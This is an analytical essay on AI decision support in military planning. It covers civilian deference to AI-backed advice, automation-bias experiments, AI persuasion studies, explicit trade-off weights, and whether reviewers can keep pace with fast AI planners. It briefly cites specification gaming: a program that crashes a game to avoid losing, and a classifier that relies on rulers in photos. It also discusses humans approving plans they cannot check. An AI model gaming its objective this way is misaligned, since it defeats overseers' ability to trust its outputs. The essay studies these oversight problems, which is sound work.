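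The episode shows that civilians can dismiss an expert's estimate, but not how they would have treated a computer's, because nobody gave them one. Echevarria acknowledges research that disputes Shinseki's figure, so a good program might have helped Shinseki's opponents. Echevarria also says, as a warning to future policymakers, that Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz eventually lost their positions. But Rumsfeld stayed in office until late 2006 and Wolfowitz left in 2005 to run the World Bank, so the penalty for overruling a general looks slow and uncertain.

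The second example is General Stanley McChrystal's 2009 assessment of the war in Afghanistan, which put heavy pressure on the Obama administration to send more troops. Echevarria asks how much more persuasive it would have been with AI-enhanced analytics behind it and the name of a respected analytics organization with a large database of counterinsurgency campaigns. The case is good evidence that a commander's advice can be hard for a president to refuse even without AI, so it tells us little about how much AI would add. The assessment also revived a partisan debate, and the two parties might well have fought over the database too.

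The step about track records is the most open to doubt. To show that old data can guide new decisions, Echevarria points to West Point's football team, which consults its analytics when deciding whether to go for it on fourth down. Coaches face that choice often, learn the result in seconds and agree on what winning means. Presidents seldom decide whether to occupy a country, and they never find out what would have happened with twice as many troops. A program could prove reliable in targeting or logistics, where similar cases recur, long before it had proved reliable in strategy. Civilians might then defer to its strategic advice because its targeting had been good.

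His argument is mainly about predictions, such as how many soldiers Iraq would need. Deferring to a better prediction may be sensible. A civilian loses more authority when a choice of w looks like a prediction. Suppose a general tells a minister that the system ranks plan A first. She accepts every prediction in the analysis but prefers plan B, because she would give up a target to save one aircraft. If the briefing contains only the ranking, she will seem to be rejecting the science and will be open to blame if the war goes badly. If the general instead tells her that plan A destroys 20 more targets and loses 30 more aircraft, she can choose plan B without disputing anything he said.

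### Whether officers defer to software

Echevarria's forecast holds only if officers rely on the software and civilians rely on the officers. Most of the experimental evidence concerns the officers. Researchers look for automation bias, which is relying too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it even when it is good. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita warn that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious mistakes, and they include Army and Navy air defense incidents among their cases. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin give an example of the opposite error, the USS Vincennes's downing of an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly and the crew rejected its output.

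For their own experiment, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recruited 236 cadets at West Point in 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An adviser then recommended an answer, and the cadet could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in training, and whether it was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey of 9,000 adults in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

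In the easier rounds, cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They did so in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, against 9.0 percent for the public. When the experimenters counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, they estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

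Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is hard to interpret. They say that they kept only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, yet the cadets' total of 516 is close to the number expected if all the easier trials with AI advice were included. If so, some of the "rejections" may come from cadets who already had the right answer. The evidence that cadets resist bad advice is stronger than the evidence that they resist good advice.

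Cadets were about as likely to switch for a human adviser as for an AI, so they gave the AI no special authority. But they switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, 8.5 percent of the time against 4.6 percent. This fits Echevarria's claim that a record of success makes advice persuasive. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of over-reliance with consistently accurate automation than with automation of uneven quality. People could therefore be more likely to miss the mistakes of a planner that is nearly always right.

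Findings about cadets may not apply to generals, and identifying an airplane in ten seconds is a different task from weighing a military campaign. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now." The public sample also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is a much larger study. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. These participants had more relevant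 experience than the cadets and a more realistic task. However, they knew that no one would die, and a unit under pressure to produce targets may behave differently.

Neither experiment deals with strategy. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that American service members questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a hypothetical war against a major rival. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) examined strategic deliberation through a conjoint experiment with officers surveyed at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers read descriptions of AI systems whose features varied at random, which allowed him to estimate how much each feature affected their trust. They trusted AI more if it had a non-lethal purpose, high precision, some human control and international oversight. He concludes that they do not defer to machines uncritically. This is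 the most senior of the three samples, but the officers only said how much they would trust an imagined system and did not have to accept or reject its advice.

Together, the experiments suggest that officers do not simply approve whatever an AI system recommends. They do not show whether a minister would challenge an officer who presented the same analysis. A new political appointee may know no more about military AI than the public sample did, and a general who privately doubts a system can still cite it to win an argument.

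### Whether AI advice persuades

The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from experiments on civilians. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, without knowing which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

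The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a neutral conversation, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Coaching did not close the gap, even though the debaters could practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

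The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

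The experiments differed from a cabinet meeting in several ways. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about issues on which many had no firm view. Nobody else was in the conversation to object, whereas ministers have colleagues and staff. The participants' answers had consequences only in the fourth experiment, where the AI persuaded people to give away more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers could, a far less serious decision than whether to bomb a target. Ministers also usually know something about the subject, and the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, whereas an AI planner may be told only to compare options.

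How the advice reaches the minister also matters. A general who speaks from an AI-written brief can't talk faster than other generals, so he is closer to the slowed-down AI. A minister who types questions into the planner herself would get the long, instant replies that worked best in the experiments, as would a general's staff if they questioned it the night before a briefing.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on them had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is less reassuring in a crisis than in an election campaign, because a leader who changes her mind for a single afternoon may approve a strike in that time.

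### Reasons civilians might not defer

Two years before Echevarria, the political scientist Risa Brooks considered many of the same problems in *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations* (War on the Rocks, 2018). She expects oversight to become harder. Political appointees will need technical training to question arguments that rest on AI. Officers already know more about military affairs than the civilians above them, and that gap will widen if officers can't explain why the machine produced its answer. Civilians may also suspect the military of hiding behind the technology to get the policy it wants.

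But Brooks notes that civilians' suspicion of AI advice can weaken the generals' influence. She recalls the 2016 match between Google's AlphaGo program and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In the second game, AlphaGo made a move so strange that Lee left the room to think about it. A civilian who hears an equally baffling recommendation about a war may discount it or consult her own AI system. AlphaGo dispelled doubts about its move by winning the game that day, but a general can't prove that a strange plan will work before the war starts. Civilian skepticism is therefore most plausible for the decisions on which Echevarria fears deference. His argument is stronger for routine advice with a track record civilians can see.

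Leaders also take a risk when they follow AI advice. Lushenko expects that if a war fails after leaders adopt a machine's recommendations, both politicians and officers could lose their jobs. Echevarria similarly writes that commanders might face censure for ignoring the official analytics or for failing to see when they should have ignored them. A minister who fears for her career therefore has reason to want a second opinion before deferring to the machine.

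McNamara's analysts provide a test of whether numbers make advice irresistible. Like AI, they had an aura of science, but people with power repeatedly overruled or ignored them. Enthoven recalls a study of the forces in Europe that counted soldiers, tanks and guns instead of divisions. It found rough parity between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but people continued to believe that the Soviets had overwhelming numbers. Some assumed that anyone with such a finding must want to disarm America. When Richard Nixon became president, he promised to "root out the whiz-kid approach from the Pentagon," which in Enthoven's view meant handing decisions back to the military.

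This history is a serious objection to the idea that quantitative advice carries authority by itself, but it is less reassuring about AI in military hands than it first appears. Enthoven's staff were civilians arguing against decorated officers who had allies in Congress. An analysis that came from the officers would have both scientific and military prestige. The failures of McNamara's analysts show that leaders can reject quantitative analysis when the military opposes it, which is easier than rejecting analysis the military supports.

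Civilians could restore some of the old balance by having the same tools as the military. Enthoven obtained clearances for his analysts so that they could study the basic intelligence data themselves instead of accepting the services' figures. A minister's staff with the planner and its data could likewise rerun plans A and B with a different w before the general arrived. The software would be of little use to them without the data.

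Echevarria expects civilians to buy their own analytics and fears this would start an arms race in which the company with the best record charges heavily for its advice. The dialogue would then have a third participant who is neither an elected politician nor an officer. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern that suppliers of persuasive AI could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will generate arguments for. A civilian leader who buys analytics to rely less on her generals might come to depend on a vendor. McNamara avoided that problem by putting the analysts on his own staff, though this protected civilian control only while the Secretary wanted their work. Enthoven said in the interview that independent evaluation needs a secretary of defense "who wants it and believes in it."

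## The view that AI can bring the criterion into the open

A defense secretary can ask his generals how many targets an aircraft is worth, but they may never have settled on a number. Some writers expect machine learning to make the question harder to avoid, because developers can't train a system to rank options until someone tells them what counts as better. If these writers are right, the software that worries Echevarria could also show civilians the criterion more clearly than a RAND briefing did.

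### Goals that software needs and politicians avoid

In *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), the economist Diane Coyle and the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller, both at Cambridge, discussed the use of machine learning where organizations have to answer for their decisions. They thought some of the hardest problems in explaining machine learning concerned the accountability of the organizations that use it, though people often treat explanation as a technical problem of seeing inside a black box.

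Coyle developed this idea in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, an essay for Brookings, an American think tank. A machine learning algorithm needs a precisely specified objective, whereas politicians often agree on a policy because nobody has spelled out what it is for. During the pandemic, for example, officials could write the rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether they mainly wanted to save jobs or get the money back. To automate decisions about the loans, they would have to pick one aim or give each a weight. Coyle thinks such openness might eventually be healthy for democracies, but she expects it to be uncomfortable and doubts that it would resolve political conflicts.

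Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) argue in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. It is very hard to detect when people make the decisions, since a manager who turns down an applicant may not know his own reasons. An algorithm has to be specified in far more detail, and investigators can test it. They can submit the same application twice with one detail changed, or change what the program optimizes and see who gains. They cannot rerun a human judge's past decisions with a different attitude to risk. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that algorithms, as organizations now use them, can also make discrimination more likely.

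A British police force has already used a written weight of this kind. *Machine learning and the myth of neutral decision making* (Manley, 2020) describes a tool that Durham Constabulary developed with the University of Cambridge. Its designers distinguished "dangerous errors," such as granting bail to someone who then reoffends violently, from "cautious errors," such as refusing bail to someone who would not have reoffended. They gave dangerous errors more weight, and the resulting model makes about twice as many cautious errors as dangerous ones.

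In a simplified version, a dangerous error counts as k times as bad as a cautious one, and p is the chance that a suspect will reoffend violently. A program that minimizes expected harm will refuse bail when k × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/(k + 1). The threshold is a 50 percent risk if the errors are weighted equally and 20 percent if k = 4. The formula doesn't determine k, but a local politician who can see the number can ask the police chief to defend it. Manley complains that designers often weight errors equally without discussing the choice, and she wants them to justify even equal weights.

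Three US Air Force officers, DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), proposed something similar for combat in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. They break a choice into four steps: listing the alternatives, listing the possible results of each, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding what each result is worth. They would leave the first three mainly to software and the fourth to people. This resembles Goldfarb and Lindsay's division between prediction and judgment, except that DeWees and colleagues want the commander to enter numbers.

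In an example from DeWees and colleagues, a commander gives 1,000 points for destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and takes off 500 for losing a fighter. Destroying one carrier without losses and destroying two carriers while losing two fighters both score 1,000, so she should be indifferent between them. If she strongly prefers one, the points don't reflect her values and she should change them. DeWees and colleagues suggest that developers help commanders refine their numbers by showing them realistic hypothetical choices.

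This is a practical way to uncover a criterion that a commander has never put into words. But with fixed points, losing her last fighter counts as no worse than losing her first, and few commanders would agree. DeWees and colleagues also don't test whether officers can give consistent answers.

### Ranking the plans at every weight

A sweep asks less of a leader. The software ranks the plans at many values of w, the number of targets one would give up to save an aircraft, and reports where the recommendation changes. This is a sensitivity analysis on the trade-off weight. For plans A and B from the earlier example, it gives these scores:

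| w | Plan A | Plan B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 70 | A |
| 0.4 | 74 | 66 | A |
| 0.6 | 66 | 64 | A |
| 0.7 | 62 | 63 | B |
| 1 | 50 | 60 | B |
| 2 | 10 | 50 | B |

The recommendation changes when w is two-thirds. The planner could tell a minister, "Plan A ranks first unless you would give up more than two targets to save three aircraft." She can respond without knowing what a trade-off weight is or deciding whether her own w is 1 or 5.

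A RAND analyst could have filled in this table with a pencil in a few minutes. The laborious part of a study was working out that plan A would destroy 90 targets and lose 40 aircraft. An analyst can reweight two finished plans without repeating that work, but a planner that gives more weight to saving aircraft might design a different plan, and somebody would have to estimate its results too.

Suppose a 1960s study team needed two weeks to design and war-game the best plan for one value of w. Covering 21 values, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, would have taken the team 42 weeks. Software that needed ten minutes per value would finish in three and a half hours. These times are invented, but with a gap like this, a minister can reasonably request plans for the whole range of weights, instead of relying on a team with time for only two or three runs to guess which weights matter.

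Extra work was not always the obstacle, however. Paxson's team had already worked through all its combinations of bomb and bomber, so it could easily have ranked them by one more ratio. The team's critics wanted it to consider different missions, which is harder to request from a program whose model contains only one mission.

A sweep can also hide a good plan. Suppose plan D destroys 78 targets and loses 25 aircraft. It beats plan A only when w is above 0.8 and plan B only when w is below about 0.53, so it never ranks first, and a report that listed only the winners would omit it. Yet a minister who has to destroy at least 75 targets and can't lose more than 30 aircraft would need plan D. The software should therefore also list every plan that no other plan matches or beats on both targets and losses.

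A sweep over w also doesn't test anything the formula leaves out. Suppose plan A would kill 15 civilians and plan B would kill 5, and let v be the number of targets one would give up to spare one civilian. The plans are now equal when 30w + 10v = 20. If v is zero, the recommendation still changes at w = 2/3. If v is 1, it changes at w = 1/3. If v is above 2, plan B ranks first even for someone who gives no weight to aircraft losses. A minister told only about the 2/3 threshold would have a figure that is correct only if civilian deaths are given no weight.

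The table might also persuade her that the country has to choose between hitting targets and saving its crews. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour 2024) challenges a similar inference in debates about AI, where people treat a formal trade-off, such as the one between a model's accuracy and its fairness, as a direct conflict between social values. The table lists only the plans the software found with the forces, bases and simulator it had. With access to a closer airfield, it might find a plan that hits more targets and saves more crews.

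### Language models and unstated goals

Coyle's premise fits the machine learning of 2020 better than the language models that followed. Developers who trained a program to sort loan applications had to define success first, whereas a language model will produce a plan with "acceptable" losses even if nobody has defined what is acceptable. Its developers did train it toward precise objectives, but these were to predict text and produce answers that people rated highly, so a minister could not learn from them what an aircraft is worth.

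She could still require a written criterion outside the model. Her staff might have the model propose twenty plans, then estimate the results in a separate simulator and rank the plans by a formula in which anyone can change w. Goecks and Waytowich built most of these parts for COA-GPT, although they used their score to compare planners, not to choose among plans.

The model could also help find w by putting hypothetical choices to the minister, as DeWees and colleagues suggest. If she prefers plan A to plan B, her w is below 2/3. If she then prefers plan C, which destroys 82 targets and loses 22 aircraft, to plan A, her w is above 4/9. These two answers narrow w to a fairly small range, provided that targets and aircraft are all she cares about.

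However, the formula can rank only the plans it receives. If all twenty lose at least 30 aircraft, no value of w will yield a cautious plan, and the minister may not realize that the model left such plans out. Her staff could ask the model for plans that suit a w of 2, but that works only if it follows the instruction. Language models therefore weaken the claim that AI forces anyone to state a criterion. People who want a written criterion can still have one, but they have to build and check the extra parts.

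### The British exam grades

Coyle's main example of an algorithm with a badly defined goal comes from 2020, when the pandemic prevented British pupils from taking their exams. Teachers submitted a likely grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, giving most weight to the school's results in earlier years. An outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than her teachers had predicted. Very small classes were exempt because they offered too little data, and this exemption favored private schools. After a few days of uproar, the government abandoned the results and awarded the teachers' grades.

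Coyle writes that the policy was meant to prevent grade inflation and that nobody had stated this aim publicly beforehand. Published documents contradict her second claim. In *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (Williamson, 2020), Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, instructed England's exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades close to that of previous years "as far as is possible." He signed the letter on 31 March, and the government published it on 3 April. On 15 April, Ofqual (2020) opened a consultation on the principles for adjusting teachers' grades. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, stated that September that 89 percent of respondents had agreed with the proposed aims.

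The direction did not specify how much this aim should count relative to a second one. In a letter of 13 August, Williamson recalled telling Parliament in March that his "over-riding priority" was for students to receive grades that reflected their work. The two aims conflict for a hard-working pupil at a school with poor past results. Any method of adjusting grades has to balance the two, and that balance corresponds to w. The case is therefore better evidence of a hidden trade-off than of a hidden objective.

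Ofqual's experts also foresaw several of the problems. Taylor said they knew about the small classes but could not find a solution. They were worried about bright students at historically weak schools, estimated that this affected about 0.2 percent of young people's grades, and relied on appeals to correct those grades. He denied that the adjustment had widened the gap between rich and poor pupils, citing Ofqual's own analysis, and doubted that a "better" algorithm would have made the results much more acceptable. Ofqual was defending itself, but its account casts doubt on Coyle's suggestion that publishing the aim might have prompted statisticians to give a useful warning.

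Publishing a criterion may not settle the argument over it. In the spring, 89 percent of those who answered the consultation accepted the principle, but in August people rejected its effect on particular pupils. A minister might likewise approve w = 0.5 in a quiet week and then balk at a plan that loses 40 aircraft. If she sees only the weights, she is approving a principle without seeing its effects, as those who answered the consultation did. She needs to see the losses under each plan while she can still change her mind.

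Coyle's deeper objection is that vagueness can be useful. People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A war cabinet might approve a raid that one minister sees as a way to destroy weapons and another as a way to reassure an ally. If the planner required them to agree on a purpose first, they might not approve anything.

A sweep preserves some of this room for compromise. Suppose one minister's w is 0.1 and another's is 0.6. Both are below two-thirds, so both can support plan A without learning how far apart they are. Under DeWees and colleagues' point system, they would have to agree on a single number before the software ran. But if the planner adds plan C to the list, the minister at 0.1 still prefers plan A, while the one at 0.6 now prefers plan C. The more alternatives the software finds, the harder it becomes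 to agree on a plan without agreeing on its purpose, so the leader of a fragile coalition may prefer a short list.

### Effects that nobody chose

Even developers who describe their design honestly may not know what it favors, as Nyrup (2022) explains in *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*. He calls a decision value-laden if someone with the same evidence and resources could reasonably have decided otherwise, and the difference affects things people care about. A decision can be value-laden even if the person who made it wasn't thinking about values.

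Nyrup divides the information that designers might disclose into three kinds. Epistemic transparency covers the justification for a result and its uncertainties. Retrospective value transparency covers the values that motivated or influenced a decision. Prospective value transparency covers the likely effects of relying on the result. A planner's developers provide the retrospective kind when they explain that they set w at 0.5 because the air force had aircraft to spare. A minister choosing a plan can usually make more use of prospective information, such as a statement that plan A will probably lose 40 aircraft and kill 15 civilians.

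Nyrup argues that most tools for explaining AI provide the epistemic kind. They vary the inputs to find which ones most affected a prediction. Like the explanations in Park and colleagues' design, they can help a minister check an estimate of losses but not put a value on the losses.

He then examines how well disclosure works for three sources of value-ladenness. One is problem formulation, the task of turning a loose goal into a problem a computer can solve. An employer who wants good staff might settle for a system that predicts sales figures, because teamwork is harder to measure. The designers of a military planner face a similar choice when they define a "destroyed" target. Retrospective disclosure works fairly well here, since designers can explain why they chose their definition.

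It works less well for inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion, because different errors harm different people. Nyrup cites a health program that used past spending to estimate how much care patients needed. Black patients tended to have less money to spend than other equally ill patients, so the program put them at a disadvantage. Designers can assign weights to the errors they know about, as the Durham team did. But a program can score well on biased data and still be wrong about the world. Discovering this requires comparing its predictions with independent evidence of what happened.

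Specification gaming is the hardest of the three to address through disclosure. Nyrup describes one program that learned to crash a computer game just before losing, and another, which classified skin lesions, that learned that malignant ones were more likely to be photographed beside a ruler. The designers of the second program never chose rulers as a criterion, so a complete and honest account of their choices would not have mentioned rulers.

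Prospective disclosure can also fail here, because someone first has to notice the effect. Nyrup notes that designers find it harder to foresee every implication of their choices as they apply these systems to more complex tasks. Crashing a game is an obvious failure, but a system might instead find a solution that favors one plausible interpretation of its designers' goals, and everyone who reviewed it might think it was working.

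The same thing could happen with plans A and B. Suppose the simulator counts inflatable decoys as targets, and 25 of plan A's 90 targets are decoys while all 70 of plan B's are real. Plan A's true score is 65 − 40w, which is below plan B's at every non-negative w. The sweep would still show the recommendation changing at two-thirds. Finer steps wouldn't reveal the error, because it lies in the definition of a target. An officer would have to examine the target list to find it.

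Nyrup concludes that designers should test the effects of their systems carefully. Setting w to extreme values can help with some of this testing. If w is very high, a planner will keep every aircraft on the ground, much as Hitch's convoy criterion kept the navy in harbor, and officers will see that the score doesn't measure everything they want. If w is zero, the planner may waste so many aircraft on worthless targets that somebody notices the decoys. This method works best for faults that produce absurd plans at the extremes, and a subtle bias toward one interpretation of the mission could go unnoticed at every setting.

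### Who can run the sweep, and who will

The sweep is reliable only if the objective is written down and the system follows it. Search and scheduling software can meet both conditions. A planner trained by reinforcement learning may not follow its written reward. It also needs retraining for each new w, so a sweep over 21 values could take 21 training runs. Developers could avoid this retraining by training the planner from the start to take w as an input, but they would still need to check that it responded correctly. A language model has a written objective only if somebody adds a formula, and even then the model may filter out plans before the formula scores them.

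Somebody also has to ask how the rankings change at other weights. Grote and Buchholz, writing about public health, expect machine learning to leave policymakers little to decide, because the model sets the payoff function and the rule for the best decision. Kleinberg and colleagues hope for the opposite, but both could be right about the same software. A minister who accepts the default weight lets the developers choose for her, but if she asks for the rankings at other weights, the same program gives her a choice she might not have known she had.

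A general who favors plan A has little reason to disclose that it ranks first only when w is below two-thirds. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to insist on being able to change the values in the software, but this gives the power to the officer, not the civilian above him. Manley's proposal would go further by having policy guidelines require developers to state and justify the objective function. A defense ministry could write a similar rule into its contracts, requiring every recommendation to include the weight at which another plan would rank first.

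Such a rule would be easy to follow with one weight, but testing every combination of five weights with ten settings each would produce 100,000 rankings. Giving a minister all of them would repeat what Hitch called "mechanitis." Someone would have to choose the few that fit in a briefing, and that person would have much of the influence that RAND's analysts once had.

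## Whether speed and volume defeat review

Someone has to check a planner's rankings before they reach a minister, and Enthoven's analysts and their readers had months to do so. Software can now produce more plans in an hour than one officer could read in a month. That volume matters less if the officer can check the rule that ranks the plans instead of reading them all.

### The yearly cycle

McNamara's Pentagon followed the federal budget calendar. Early in the year, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him what forces they thought the country needed. Over the summer, his analysts drafted memoranda to the president, each covering one group of forces and giving the alternatives, their costs and McNamara's reasons for his choice. He sent the drafts to the armed services and the Joint Chiefs for comment, revised them, and put his decisions into the budget that went to Congress in January.

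Drafts of *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, the memorandum on strategic forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, are dated 14 July, 1 October and 1 November 1965. Reviewers had 110 days between the first and last drafts to find mistakes. An officer who disliked the criterion could object in writing, and another month of argument did little harm because the forces were still years away.

Even at this pace, people complained about the amount of paper. Wilfred McNeil, the Pentagon's comptroller from 1949 to 1959, said in a 1972 interview that the budget system "got pretty complicated" under McNamara. Acquisition Talk's blog post *You can’t make decisions based on 40,000 pages of paper* (2022) quotes the interview and takes its title from his complaint. At two minutes a page, reading 40,000 pages would take 1,333 hours, or nearly eight months of forty-hour weeks. McNeil was a partisan source, since he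 had run the system that McNamara replaced. But if his figure is even roughly right, the Secretary must have relied on summaries, and the people who wrote them decided what to leave out.

Some studies were too large to read even before McNamara arrived. Checking the 400,000 combinations in Paxson's bomber study at five minutes each would have taken one person about 16 working years. The Air University's critics didn't need to check every combination, because they could tell from the study's assumptions which missions it had left out.

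### The DASH experiments

The best-known figures on the speed of AI planners come from a US Air Force series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each round, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building and testing tools with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

The second round, DASH-2, took place in July 2025. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes how six companies and an Air Force team built programs to choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Battle managers tried them in 45-minute simulations, often with the developers beside them, and the experimenters compared crews with and without the software.

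Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the program, told reporters that in DASH-2 human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in "roughly eight seconds." Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the staff took 320 seconds per plan and the software 0.8, making the software 400 times as fast. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the machines were sixteen times as fast and produced thirty times as many solutions. The two officers may have timed different things, such as the software alone and the software with a person choosing from its list. Until the gap is explained, 400 is best treated as the highest claim for DASH-2 and not as an established result.

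*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem and one every 0.6 seconds. The solutions matched weapons to targets and were much smaller than a campaign plan. Some would not have worked. General Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right kind of sensor for the weather, and Ohlund said the software's error rate was comparable to that of people.

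In DASH-3, held that autumn, the software had to produce fuller tactical plans. American, Canadian and British personnel faced problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems generated courses of action in under a minute, and that 97 percent of those from the best system were "viable" and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

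Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately gave the operators problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people forgot or misremembered under stress. The company with the best result had reworked every spreadsheet and narrative in the package so that its software could process them. None of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

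The Air Force also evaluated its own experiment, and the comparison is between the best of several systems and typical human performance. A different choice of crew or system could have narrowed the gap.

Even a perfect viability score would not solve the criterion problem. A plan is viable if forces could carry it out, and in the running example both plan A and plan B are viable. A planner that always recommended the costlier of two viable plans could still score 97 percent.

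The Air Force made the task more complicated in May 2026 by combining three kinds of tool. The first recommended actions against a target, the second ranked the means of carrying them out, and the third added the supporting forces. In Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a captain recalls that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the software they finished five or six in that time. This is one participant's account, and his team had had a week's practice. Still, a five- or sixfold gain in finished work is a better indication of what a commander would notice than the time a program takes to write a plan. The Air Force was still analyzing the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* appeared.

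Henley's official account (2026), *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, describes a further round in July but gives no figures for speed or viability. Ohlund said the Air Force was now presenting people with ambiguous problems in which they had to "weigh trade-offs," which is closer to the difficulty that occupied Hitch. But Henley doesn't report what weights the crews or the software used.

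### Reading the plans

Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a plan. The DASH-2 staff took 16 minutes to write three plans, which she could check in 15, so she could keep up with them. The software wrote ten plans in eight seconds, and those would take her 50 minutes to check. If she checks every plan, writing and checking take 620 seconds per plan with human planners and about 301 with software. The software writes plans 400 times as fast, but it makes the whole process only about twice as fast. A commander who wants more of the advertised speed has to let some plans through unchecked.

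At five minutes per plan, checking 6,000 plans would take 500 hours, so the Air Force would need 500 reviewers to keep pace with one program that produced that many every hour. Five minutes is an invented figure and may be too long for matching a weapon to a target, but even at ten seconds per plan, one reviewer would need nearly 17 hours.

The crews had about 20 problems, and the software ranked its answers according to the commander's intent. An officer could read the top three answers for each problem in five hours instead of making 6,000 decisions. But she would see only 1 percent of the options, selected by the ranking rule. If a plan with far fewer losses ranked fortieth, she would never know about it.

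Reading plans at random avoids this problem, but the sample may include none of the flawed plans. If a fraction f of the plans are flawed, a random sample of n plans misses them all with a probability of about (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a batch of 6,000 plans, assuming that the officer can read 12 plans an hour and recognizes every flaw she sees.

| Share of plans with a flaw | Chance of finding one in an hour | Plans needed for a 95 percent chance | Reading time |
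|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 99 percent | 9 | 45 minutes |
| 3 percent | 31 percent | about 100 | about 8 hours |
| 0.5 percent | 6 percent | about 600 | about 50 hours |

An hour's spot check will usually catch a poor planner but will likely miss a good planner's rare mistakes. The enemy's control of the fighting in Vietnam was such a common pattern that Enthoven's office could likewise detect it from incomplete records.

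Samples are even less useful for finding a bad criterion, because each plan can be sound even when the criterion is bad. An officer who reads only plan A sees a workable attack. She has to see it ranked above plan B to tell that the software values an aircraft at less than two-thirds of a target. This means comparing plans, including some that the software rejected, and an officer who is behind on her reading is unlikely to ask for those.

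The Air Force's own plans give some support to the view that volume defeats review. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund describes the computer doing the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing" while a person will "just make some final decisions." Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosts the experiments, says a human will always have the final decision. He may be right, but that person could approve every strike without examining why the computer ranked one option first.

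### Checking the rule

The counterargument is that 6,000 plans from one program don't need 6,000 separate reviews. Five staff officers might have five different ideas of acceptable losses, so a reviewer has to examine each officer's work. A program that applies one written formula uses the same weight for losses, w, in every plan. A reviewer can check that number once and re-rank all the plans by changing it.

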